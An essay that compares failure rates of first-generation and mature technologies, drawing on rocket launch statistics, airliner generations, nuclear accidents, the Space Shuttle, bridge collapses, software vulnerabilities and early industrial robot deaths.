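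The FAA limits the risk that launches may pose to the public, so it needs to estimate each new rocket's chance of failure. In 2000 it proposed a crude rule that assumed a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15, and after that used the rocket's own record. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) described that method as rigid and offered a more flexible one. A study of past launches had found that the chance of failure on a new rocket's first two flights depended greatly on who had built it. Worldwide, between 1980 and 2002, developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

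A developer counted as "experienced" if it had already produced at least one rocket with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less, which is a low bar. Under the guide's reference values, a rocket that has flown twice without failing has a failure probability of 28%, so two successful launches were apparently enough to qualify.

The numbers are small, but the difference is probably real. If experience made no difference, the newcomers would have at least 8 of the 13 failures by chance about once in 43 times. That calculation treats the launches as independent, which is not quite true, because a rocket that fails twice may fail for the same reason both times.

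### Newcomers with new engines

In the 2025 draft's larger count, new rockets from new operators failed on 19 of their 67 first and second flights, or 28%. The FAA sorts these flights into three groups according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the rocket used a brand-new engine. Rockets failed on 10 of 14 flights in the "High" group, 4 of 27 in the "Medium" group and 5 of 26 in the "Low" group.

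The draft does not specify which combination each label covers, but it elsewhere defines "brand new launch developers" as those with no previous experience who are also using a new engine, and these are almost certainly the "High" group. Despite their labels, "Medium" rockets failed slightly less often than "Low" ones. The FAA says the results for these two groups overlap too much to justify separating them.

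To decide whether groups differ, the FAA uses a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure probability is, given the record. Two numbers fix its shape:

*a = failures + 0.5*

*b = successes + 0.5*

The halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a conventional starting point for someone who has no information yet. It has the weight of a single imaginary flight, half failure and half success. The average of the distribution, which serves as the estimate, is *a/(a + b)*. For the worst group this is

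*10.5 / (10.5 + 4.5) = 10.5 / 15 = 0.70*

The raw proportion, 10 in 14, is 0.71, so the prior makes little difference here. The prior matters more when there are very few flights. After two successes and no failures, the raw proportion of failures is zero, which would mean that the rocket cannot fail. The Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

Fourteen flights is a small sample. The distribution for the worst group has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the true failure rate for such newcomers could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. Even so, this distribution hardly overlaps those for the other groups.

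Outside the worst group, new operators failed in only 9 of 53 flights, or 17%, which is lower than the 28% that the 2005 guide gives for experienced developers. The two documents define their groups differently and may cover different years, so this comparison doesn't show that newcomers do better than veterans. Still, being a new operator does not seem to be enough to produce a failure rate of 70%. That rate appears to require both a team that has never built a rocket and an engine that has never flown. A new team that buys a proven engine benefits from corrections that others have already made.

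The FAA's *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) presents the 67 flights as an example of how to use the method, not as an official failure rate. The agency announced the draft circular in August 2025 and asked for comments by 24 September. It was still a draft when last checked in April 2026, and was not on the FAA's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*.

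### Why another count finds one failure in ten

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), Robert Cross of NASA's Johnson Space Center and William Vesely, a NASA retiree, also looked at the first two flights of new rockets but found a much lower failure rate. They counted 15 failures in 151 launches, about 1 in 10, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

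| Source | Launches | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2005 guide | Developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| FAA, 2005 guide | Experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | New operators, first two flights of new rockets | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | The worst group of those operators | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Cross and Vesely | Experienced US developers, first two flights of new or modified rockets, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |

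Most of the difference comes from the sample. Cross and Vesely left out every developer with fewer than five successful launches, which is a stricter test of experience than the FAA's in 2005. They also counted an existing rocket as new if it had a significant modification, such as a new engine, a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters. Their list includes nine configurations each of the Atlas V and the Delta IV. An Atlas V with one more booster than the last one counts as new, although most of its design has flown before.

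The definitions of failure also differ, since Cross and Vesely count lost missions and the FAA counts events that could endanger the public. A satellite that reaches orbit and then doesn't work may count only under the first definition, while a rocket that delivers its satellite but drops debris in the wrong place counts only under the second. Because each definition includes events that the other leaves out, the difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap between 10% and 70%.

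So the figures are compatible, and they suggest that "first version" is a matter of degree. The failure rate is about 10% when an experienced team launches something new or modified, and about 70% when everything is new, including the team. The two estimates near 70% do not confirm each other, because the FAA may have counted some of the same launches in both, even though it made them twenty years apart.

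### What goes wrong, and why predictions miss it

Cross and Vesely also recorded which part of the rocket failed. Three of the 15 failures happened when the stages separated and three when the rocket shed its fairing, the shell that protects the payload. Upper-stage engines caused three more. First-stage engines and avionics (the electronics that guide the rocket) caused two each, and a solid-fuel motor and a steering mechanism caused one each. Nine of the 15 therefore involved separations or upper-stage engines, which have to work high above the ground after a violent ascent. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, and Cross and Vesely blame some early failures on errors that remain because developers can do only limited testing of the whole system before it flies.

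This also helps explain why developers tend to expect too few failures. A probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method, estimates the chance of failure from models of what can go wrong. According to Cross and Vesely, these assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and flights have eliminated many of the early problems. The assessments leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature. The FAA similarly warns in its draft that real-world reliability is typically far lower than developers aim for, at least until a system is very mature.

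To better estimate the chance that a rocket will fail on its first flight, Cross and Vesely add up the historical failure rates of its parts. For an imaginary rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel motors, they estimate a 13.4% chance of failure. This is higher than the average of 10% because the rocket has more engines than most.

That figure is for a rocket whose parts are all new. If the rocket uses solid motors and upper-stage engines from earlier rockets, those parts count as having already flown five times, while the first-stage engines, fairing, separation system and software still count as new. The estimate then falls to about 9%. Most of the risk remains because it comes from the untried parts.

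### Failing in flight or on the test stand

Developers can find faults before the first launch or during it. According to the FAA's draft, rockets from developers with a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally fail more often on their first flights. US government programmes traditionally looked for weaknesses and dealt with them before launching anything.

A high failure rate on early flights is therefore partly a choice. In the growth model, the operating hours can accumulate on a test stand or in the air. A company that skips a year of ground tests may have no more faults in its first design than a cautious rival, but it finds them in public, and each one counts in the launch statistics. Cross and Vesely suggest that a developer who finds and corrects all the hidden defects before the first flight can start with the failure rate of a rocket that has already flown ten times.

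The FAA suggests the value of the payload as one clue to how carefully a developer has worked, since some flights are only demonstrations and others carry an expensive satellite or people. If newcomers fly demonstrations more often, some of their failures reflect a willingness to lose rockets rather than ignorance of how to build them, which complicates the comparison with experienced developers. None of the published counts separates these two causes. Failing fast makes sense only when the developer can afford to lose the machine and a failure does not hurt anyone.

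### Do the rockets get better, or do the bad ones disappear?

Cross and Vesely estimate that their imaginary rocket's chance of failure starts at 1 in 7 and falls to 1 in 14 after one flight, 1 in 41 after five and 1 in 75 after ten. Each flight adds about seven to the second number.

These estimates assume that every flight succeeds, which makes them easy to misread. A rocket that flies ten times without failing gets the same estimate whether its builders corrected faults along the way or it was reliable from the start. In the second case, only the builders' knowledge of the rocket has improved.

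Real launch records have a similar problem. Cross and Vesely plotted successes and failures by flight number and found that failures became rarer over the first ten flights and were more or less random after that. But only some designs reach a tenth flight. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025), a survey of small rockets, reports that the company ABL raised more than $500 million, lost its first rocket in a failed launch in 2023 and turned to missiles the following year. Rocket Lab has launched its Electron rocket more than 70 times. ABL's failure is included in the record of first flights, but ABL has no tenth flight to include. Some of the fall in the failure rate must come from designs like ABL's dropping out, just as the bad machines dropped out of the batch of 1,000.

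It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to repair. Cross and Vesely think it depends on how well the developer finds and corrects problems, and engineers who investigate every failure very likely fix some faults. But under the FAA's draft, a developer that has corrected a fault must normally keep counting the old failure in full, and may give it less weight only if there is enough evidence that the correction works.

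The draft also includes a way to check whether a developer's estimates have become too optimistic. After a failure, the developer counts the flights since the previous failure and compares that number with *1/(1.5 × P)*, where *P* is the chance of failure it had predicted. For a rocket with a predicted chance of 8%, the result is 8.3, so the developer should reconsider its method if the two failures are eight or fewer flights apart. A gap of 30 flights, as in the FAA's example, is no cause for concern.

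An industry's overall failure rate may not fall even if each design becomes more reliable. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and that this rate has not significantly improved in fifty years. One likely reason is that operators keep introducing new designs. Suppose one launch in ten is an early flight by a new operator, with a 28% chance of failure, and the other nine have a 3% chance each. The overall failure rate is then 5.5%, and the new operators' flights account for about half the failures. The rate would stay at 5.5% as long as new operators kept entering at the same pace, even if each of them later built a reliable rocket.

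The latest figures are a little better. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counts eight failures in 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024, or about 3%. A 5% rate would have meant about 13 failures, though the improvement in a single year may be partly luck. Two of the eight failures were of the same new rocket, Japan's KAIROS, which failed on its first flight in March and again in December.

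## Did other technologies become safer after their first generation?

When a rocket fails on its first flight, the company often loses only money. Airliners, reactors and bridges put people at risk from their first day of service, and their safety records go back decades. Airliners and reactors now have fewer accidents per use than they once did, but some of the worst accidents happened long after the first machines were built and involved designs that engineers thought they understood.

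### Airliners

Airliners are the best test, because the industry counts flights as well as crashes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their technology. The first had dials and gauges in the cockpit, and the second had better autopilots and autothrottles. The third, the "glass cockpit" jets of the 1980s, added electronic displays and computers that manage navigation. The fourth and newest, which began with the Airbus A320, uses fly-by-wire, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the wings and tail and can block any that would make the aircraft lose control.

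Each rate below is a ten-year average. For the two older generations, the average covers the last ten years before they fell below about a million flights a year.

| Generation | In service from | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft lost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jets | 1952 | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Better autopilots | 1964 | about 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
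| Glass cockpit | 1980 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Even after engineers had spent two decades correcting early jets, a flight on one was about 60 times as likely to end in a fatal accident as a flight on a fly-by-wire jet is now. But Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, training and a stronger safety culture, which would have made the old jets safer too.

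Comparing glass-cockpit with fly-by-wire jets is fairer because both rates cover the same ten years, and the difference is only about threefold. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of the fly-by-wire flights in 2025. It also counts Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as a glass-cockpit jet, so two crashes of a nearly new aircraft raise the older generation's rate.

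The types of accident that became rare are better evidence that the technology helped. Glass-cockpit jets, which have navigation displays and terrain warnings, fly into the ground under full control 87% less often than the generation before them. Fly-by-wire jets, which have protection against loss of control, lose control in flight 91% less often than glass-cockpit jets. General improvements in training would probably have reduced all types of accident more evenly.

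Airbus starts plotting each generation in its tenth year of service, so its figures cannot show whether a new generation was worse in its second year than in its ninth. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers the industry's early years, and Boeing calls the improvement in fatal accident rates during the first decade of the jet age dramatic.

The number of fatal airline accidents also roughly halved between the last two decades, because the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. This is the opposite of the invented example at the start, where deaths rose because use grew faster than safety improved.

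Airbus and Boeing both leave the deadliest crash of 2025 out of their accident counts. In June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost engine thrust soon after take-off and 260 people died, about three times as many as in all the fatal accidents the two manufacturers counted that year. The crash did not meet their criteria because investigators had not yet classified its cause, and Boeing's table shows no 787 losses. IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes the crash. According to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025 while deaths rose from 244 to 394. Adding one fatal accident would barely change a ten-year rate, even though a single crash can account for most of a year's deaths.

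### Four versions of the Boeing 737

Boeing also gives a separate rate for each type of aircraft, so readers can follow one design through several versions. The rates below cover crashes that killed someone on board and destroyed the aircraft.

| Version, oldest first | Fatal losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600, -700, -800 and -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
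| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The first three rows look like typical reliability growth, although the later versions also flew in safer decades. The rate then more than triples for the MAX. Two crashes are a small number, and an aircraft exactly as safe as the previous version would have had about a one in eight chance of at least two by now. But both crashes happened within two years of the MAX's first commercial flights and had the same cause, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

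*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause to Boeing's decision to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and airlines could avoid expensive pilot simulator training if regulators certified the result as a variant of the old model. The new engines were larger than the airframe was designed for and changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

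MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it in time. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

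So although the MAX was the fourth version of the 737, and its name and certificate emphasised what it shared with earlier versions, the danger came from a component that was itself in its first version.

### Reactors have fewer accidents but a worse extreme

Engineers still follow rules drawn from early nuclear accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, give examples from a presentation by an executive in the Russian nuclear industry. After operators lost control of the chain reaction at EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho that started up in 1951, designers had to make sure that a rise in a reactor's power would tend to slow the reaction down. The 1957 Windscale accident led to the principle of placing several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to new emergency instructions and control-room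 simulators for individual plants.

To find out whether the lessons worked, Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They put a dollar cost on each accident, counting each death as $6 million, and divided the number of accidents costing over $20 million by the number of reactors in operation. This rate fell steeply from the 1970s and dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986. Since then it has been roughly flat, at two or three accidents per thousand reactors per year, or about one a year worldwide.

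Typical damage fell too. The median accident above the $20 million threshold cost $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became much larger relative to the rest. Wheatley and colleagues describe the later accidents with a Pareto distribution, which gives the share of them that cost more than *x* million dollars:

*share above x = (x/20)^(−0.55)*

For every 100 accidents that cost at least $20 million, the formula predicts that 28 will cost over $200 million, 8 over $2 billion and 2 over $20 billion. Because the number of accidents falls by less than a factor of four with each tenfold increase in cost, the distribution has no finite average. The "harm per failure" in a calculation of total risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether the worst accident has happened yet. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174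 accidents.

Early reactors had more accidents each, but the catastrophes came later. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control of a complex system may prevent small accidents but lead to rare extreme ones. They also think the industry may have started reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without making anyone safer. Reactor size probably matters too. An experimental reactor in a desert can do only limited damage, whereas a commercial plant holds far more radioactive material and usually has people living nearby. The estimate of the extreme end is based on 59 accidents, so the exact exponent is less certain than the general pattern.

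Engineers' predictions about nuclear accidents were too optimistic, as they were for new rockets. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares simulated accidents with a database of 99 real ones and finds that accidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than the simulations predicted. It also counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, 400 reactors would together have one every 5 to 13 years.

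### The Space Shuttle's first 25 flights

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle mission. People often cite this as a failure of a mature machine. That description depends on whether the Shuttle had become safer during its first 24 missions, which NASA later tried to determine.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used everything NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to calculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. By the end, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start, but it had fallen unevenly. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger, and then dropped in steps after the *Challenger* accident and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. It sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

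According to NASA figures in a press report reposted on the forum collectSPACE, the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine space shuttle flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At the time, managers put it at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at about 1 in 100.

If the later figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 missions without losing a Shuttle:

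*(8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15 ≈ 0.07*

The 24 safe flights are therefore some evidence that the later figures are too pessimistic. They are not evidence for the managers' figure, because even with a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, 24 successes in a row would be more likely than not. By 2004, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57, according to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*.

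The Shuttle's 25th flight, on which *Challenger* was lost, was about as dangerous as its first, so *Challenger* is a poor example of a machine that became dangerous with age.

Before the Challenger launch, NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened next "normalization of deviance." As Barkett and colleagues retell it, everyone treated each flight that survived the damage as confirmation that the damage was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. By then the burden of proof had reversed, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, which they could not do, instead of someone having to show that it was safe.

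If a seal erodes without failing, it had enough margin that day, but it was not working as designed. The managers who considered only the margin were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to show that a careless organisation can kill people even when it has no urgent need to beat a rival. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the pressure to launch after several delays. The two accounts are compatible, because an organisation can put itself under pressure without a competitor.

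### Bridges that outgrew their designs

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that major bridges had failed in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and around 1970, roughly 30 years apart. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, each design followed an approach the profession accepted at the time. Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as the accepted method required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges became decisive in later, larger ones.

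The clearest case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States, which collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles an hour. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the early 19th century, so John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his own bridges with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that, by the 1900s, designers had largely stopped considering how wind moves a bridge. They wanted lighter, more elegant bridges, so they gradually left out the stiffening.

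The deck of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of New York's George Washington Bridge, and weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. It also had no stiffening trusses. Other slender suspension bridges had already begun to move in the wind. When engineers rebuilt Tacoma Narrows after it collapsed, they included stiffening trusses.

So designers can also forget a lesson. Those who had seen bridges fall knew why the trusses were there, but their successors had seen only bridges that stood. According to the abstract of *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, engineers seem to have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as the century of bridge building before Tacoma Narrows.

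Henry Petroski's *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) describes an earlier example. In 1846 a British inspector disliked the way Robert Stephenson's Dee Bridge combined cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties, but he approved it, virtually admitting that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. His reasoning was much the same as NASA's about the O-rings. The bridge, the longest of its type, collapsed the following year.

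Other bridges in the series fit less well. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in 1879 with a train and 75 passengers on it, was very long, but none of its individual spans went beyond contemporary experience. Its designer had allowed for perhaps a fifth of the wind force that struck it that night, and the president of the court of inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". The box-girder bridges that collapsed in Wales and Melbourne in 1970 killed 39 people. Firth's *Learning from history* describes steel box girders as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so those collapses could just as easily illustrate the dangers of a first generation.

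The 30-year interval deserves little weight. Someone who can choose which of 143 accidents count as major can probably find five that are evenly spaced. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as a point for discussion. Petroski went further and forecast a failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to a tower. No such bridge collapsed. Two new footbridges, in Paris and London, swayed so much that the authorities closed them, and Petroski counted these as fulfilling his prediction. He did not count the fatal collapse of a road bridge in Minneapolis in 2007, because it was caused by undersized steel plates rather than a new type of behaviour.

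The explanation does not depend on the timetable. The footbridge designers had not allowed for the sideways push of people walking, which had never mattered on earlier footbridges but became important when the bridge's natural rhythm was close to that of footsteps. When the bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance and made the swaying worse. But none of this research includes a count of how many bridges of each type were standing, so we cannot tell from it whether a bridge of an established type was more or less likely to fall than one of the first.

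### Why attackers are slow to exploit new software

Software seems ideally suited to becoming more reliable, because one correction can reach every copy. Users find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, and more slowly as developers fix them. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues expected security flaws to follow the same pattern, since the flaws easiest to exploit should all still be there on the first day.

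Clark and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and web browsers. For each release, they compared the wait for the first publicly reported flaw that an attacker could exploit with the wait from that flaw to the second. The first wait was longer for 431 releases, or 62%. It would have been longer about half the time if people found flaws at a steady rate, and less often if flaws behaved like ordinary bugs. They called the wait before the first flaw a "honeymoon", and its median length was 110 days.

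The result varied between 49% and 71% from year to year. Releases of the same program share much of their code, so these are not 700 independent tests. But the quiet period appeared in every class of software studied.

Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. An attacker has to learn how a program works before finding a first flaw, and can then find later ones faster. In support of this explanation, releases with a lot of old code had shorter quiet periods, presumably because attackers already knew that code, although programmers often assume that code which has survived years of use is safer. In earlier research on the operating system OpenBSD, 61% of the original code was still present 15 releases later, and it contained 62% of the security flaws that people had found.

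Technologies usually do more harm early on, when they have more faults, but the quiet period reverses this pattern for software. New software has the most flaws on the day it is released, when it is also relatively safe from attack. Bridges and booster seals have no opponents studying how to break them. If a machine does have opponents, a good record in its first months may only mean that they have not yet learned how it works.

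### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly a response to Three Mile Island, that catastrophic accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties, however long the technology has been in use. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Correcting a fault removes one path to disaster, but such a system has more possible combinations of faults than anyone can list.

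The accident at Three Mile Island fits his description. As Barkett and colleagues recount, a relief valve stuck open, and the control room instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. Operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. They had been trained for the problems people expected, which did not include this combination.

Perrow did not apply the theory to every disaster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that in the 1999 edition of his book he blamed *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal on serious management failures that better managers could have avoided. People who cite *Challenger* or Chernobyl as "normal accidents" therefore disagree with Perrow.

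Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) summarises the traits they found these "high-reliability organisations" share. For example, staff practise combining familiar procedures in new ways so that they can improvise well in an emergency. Dietterich concludes that where the stakes are high, an AI system and the people who use it must together meet the same standard.

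The evidence on improvisation is mixed, because Barkett and colleagues partly blame it for the Three Mile Island accident. Operators at the plant had handled small problems with informal workarounds for years, and these gradually became normal practice. Reliable organisations may avoid this danger because they rehearse their improvisation, whereas the workarounds at Three Mile Island went unreported, so nobody analysed the problems behind them.

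A weakness of this reply is that researchers chose to study these organisations because they had few accidents, and some may have been lucky. By December 1985, a month before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 23 Shuttle missions without losing a crew, and a researcher could easily have included it among them.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile the two theories. Organisations tend to drift away from their safety practices. A highly reliable organisation limits this drift and can still manage incidents, but if its practices break down, an unlikely event can lead to the type of accident Perrow described. This is plausible but hard to test, because after any accident someone can say the organisation must have stopped being reliable.

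Accident rates only partly support Perrow. He did not specify how often accidents must happen, so a falling rate would contradict him only if it reached zero. The rate for reactors has been flat since Chernobyl, roughly as one would expect if their complexity set a minimum. But airliners are also complex and can leave pilots very little time to react, and their risk per flight is still falling, so decades of corrections have not yet brought it to whatever minimum exists.

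Barkett and colleagues think that new technologies are more prone to drift than old ones. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. In a new field, no accidents have yet shown what the standards should be, so current industry practice becomes the standard.

### The failures people remember

Cases in which success led to disaster are vivid and often retold, which may make them seem more common than they are. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how organisations drift into failure but not how often they do. Formal inquiries seldom examine organisations that ignored a warning and avoided disaster.

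Early successes also go unnoticed. According to Boeing's figures, no airline has yet lost an Airbus A380, A220 or A330neo, and few people could name the first successful bridge of any type. Someone judging from memory will compare spectacular failures from early and late generations and leave out nearly everything that worked.

The counts of flights, reactors and software releases are better evidence because they include the uneventful cases, but they also have gaps. Wheatley and colleagues relied on English-language sources and believe that small accidents are under-reported. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a historical database of the accidents it has rated.

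Governments sometimes hide failures altogether. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* describes a box-girder bridge that fell at Zeulenroda in East Germany in 1973, killing four people. The collapse happened on an anniversary of the building of the Berlin Wall, and the authorities kept it secret. Bridge engineers elsewhere were trying to understand why other box girders had collapsed, but they learned of this one only after the Wall came down.

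## How dangerous were the first robots at work and on the road?

The first robot in a car plant began removing parts from a die-casting machine in 1961, according to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. The first known death came in 1979 and was nothing like the magazine stories in which robots turn on their makers.

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack where a one-ton robot was fetching parts. The robot hit him on the head and killed him. It kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, write that the workers had decided the robot was too slow and someone asked Williams to help speed things up, but the Michigan appeals judge Sullivan wrote that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction.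 The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. The family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

Kenji Urada died in 1981 at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, where he had gone to deal with a malfunctioning robot. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes four deaths in Japan, and Urada is probably the unnamed repairman in the first. The repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. The second victim climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. The third restarted a robot before he was fully clear of it. In the fourth case, a worker started a welding robot without realising that a colleague was still beside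 it.

As far as these accounts show, none of the robots made an unprogrammed movement. Murashov and colleagues point out that most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, so they move the same way whether or not a person is in the way. Where there was a malfunction, it led to harm by bringing somebody within the robot's reach. A robot that often jams is therefore dangerous even if the jams themselves are harmless, and making it more reliable should save lives by giving people fewer reasons to go near it.

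### A safety device that killed

In July 1984 an American die-cast operator died in a similar way. He had 15 years' experience and had completed a week's training on the robot earlier that month. The robot repeated a 27-step cycle about once a minute, behind a safety rail with a gate. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* records gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends of the rail. The operator went behind the rail with an air hose, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole.

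The company had installed the pole to stop the robot's arm if it ever moved erratically. The arm was moving as programmed when it stalled against the man's chest, and it kept pressing because it had not completed the movement. A colleague at the next machine noticed that the hose had been hissing for 10 or 15 minutes and found him. The man died five days later. The pole, meant to protect against a malfunction, had made it deadly to stand there while the robot worked normally.

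Sanderson and colleagues thought the man's own behaviour may have been the major cause, since his training had warned him not to enter the robot's workspace. The International Labor Organization also blamed most robot accidents on human error, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns". But designers can foresee that people will keep entering a robot's workspace if scrap collects there and parts get stuck.

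The researchers and the CDC (1985), the government's public health agency, both called this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, but a robot had killed Williams five years earlier. If federal safety researchers missed his case, they surely missed many less serious injuries from the same period.

### From fences to force limits

After the 1984 death, the company replaced its rail with a fence that covered the gaps. That December, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) issued an alert, *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), which recommended barriers with interlocked gates that stop the robot when someone opens them. As a backup, NIOSH suggested motion sensors, floor sensors or light curtains, which are beams that stop the robot when a person breaks them.

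Fences protect people who don't need to go near a robot much better than they protect the workers who repair it. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents in Japan still happened most often when people entered the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. Layne found the same pattern in American deaths, at least 24 of which occurred during maintenance. These workers' main protection is lockout, which means shutting off the power and locking the switch before going in. It works only if they do it every time, even when they are just freeing a jammed part.

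Guards can also be too coarse to detect individual limbs. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, recommends guards that can detect them and measures to reduce finger amputations.

Collaborative robots, or "cobots", work beside people without a fence, so their designers have to make contact less harmful. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on how hard a cobot may press on or strike each part of the body, though a cobot that stays within them can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife. ISO added the limits to its main standard for industrial robots in 2025.

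### Did factory robots become safer?

The earliest accident rate comes from Sweden, where researchers found about one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that robot accidents in South Korea injured 369 operators between 2009 and 2019, with no more than 49 in any year. At the Swedish rate, fewer than 2,000 robots would have caused 49 accidents. South Korea must have had far more robots than that, because it was one of five countries that together bought about 160,000 in 2014 alone, so its accident rate per robot must have been much lower. Part of the difference may be that the Swedish figure includes accidents too minor to appear in Korean records.

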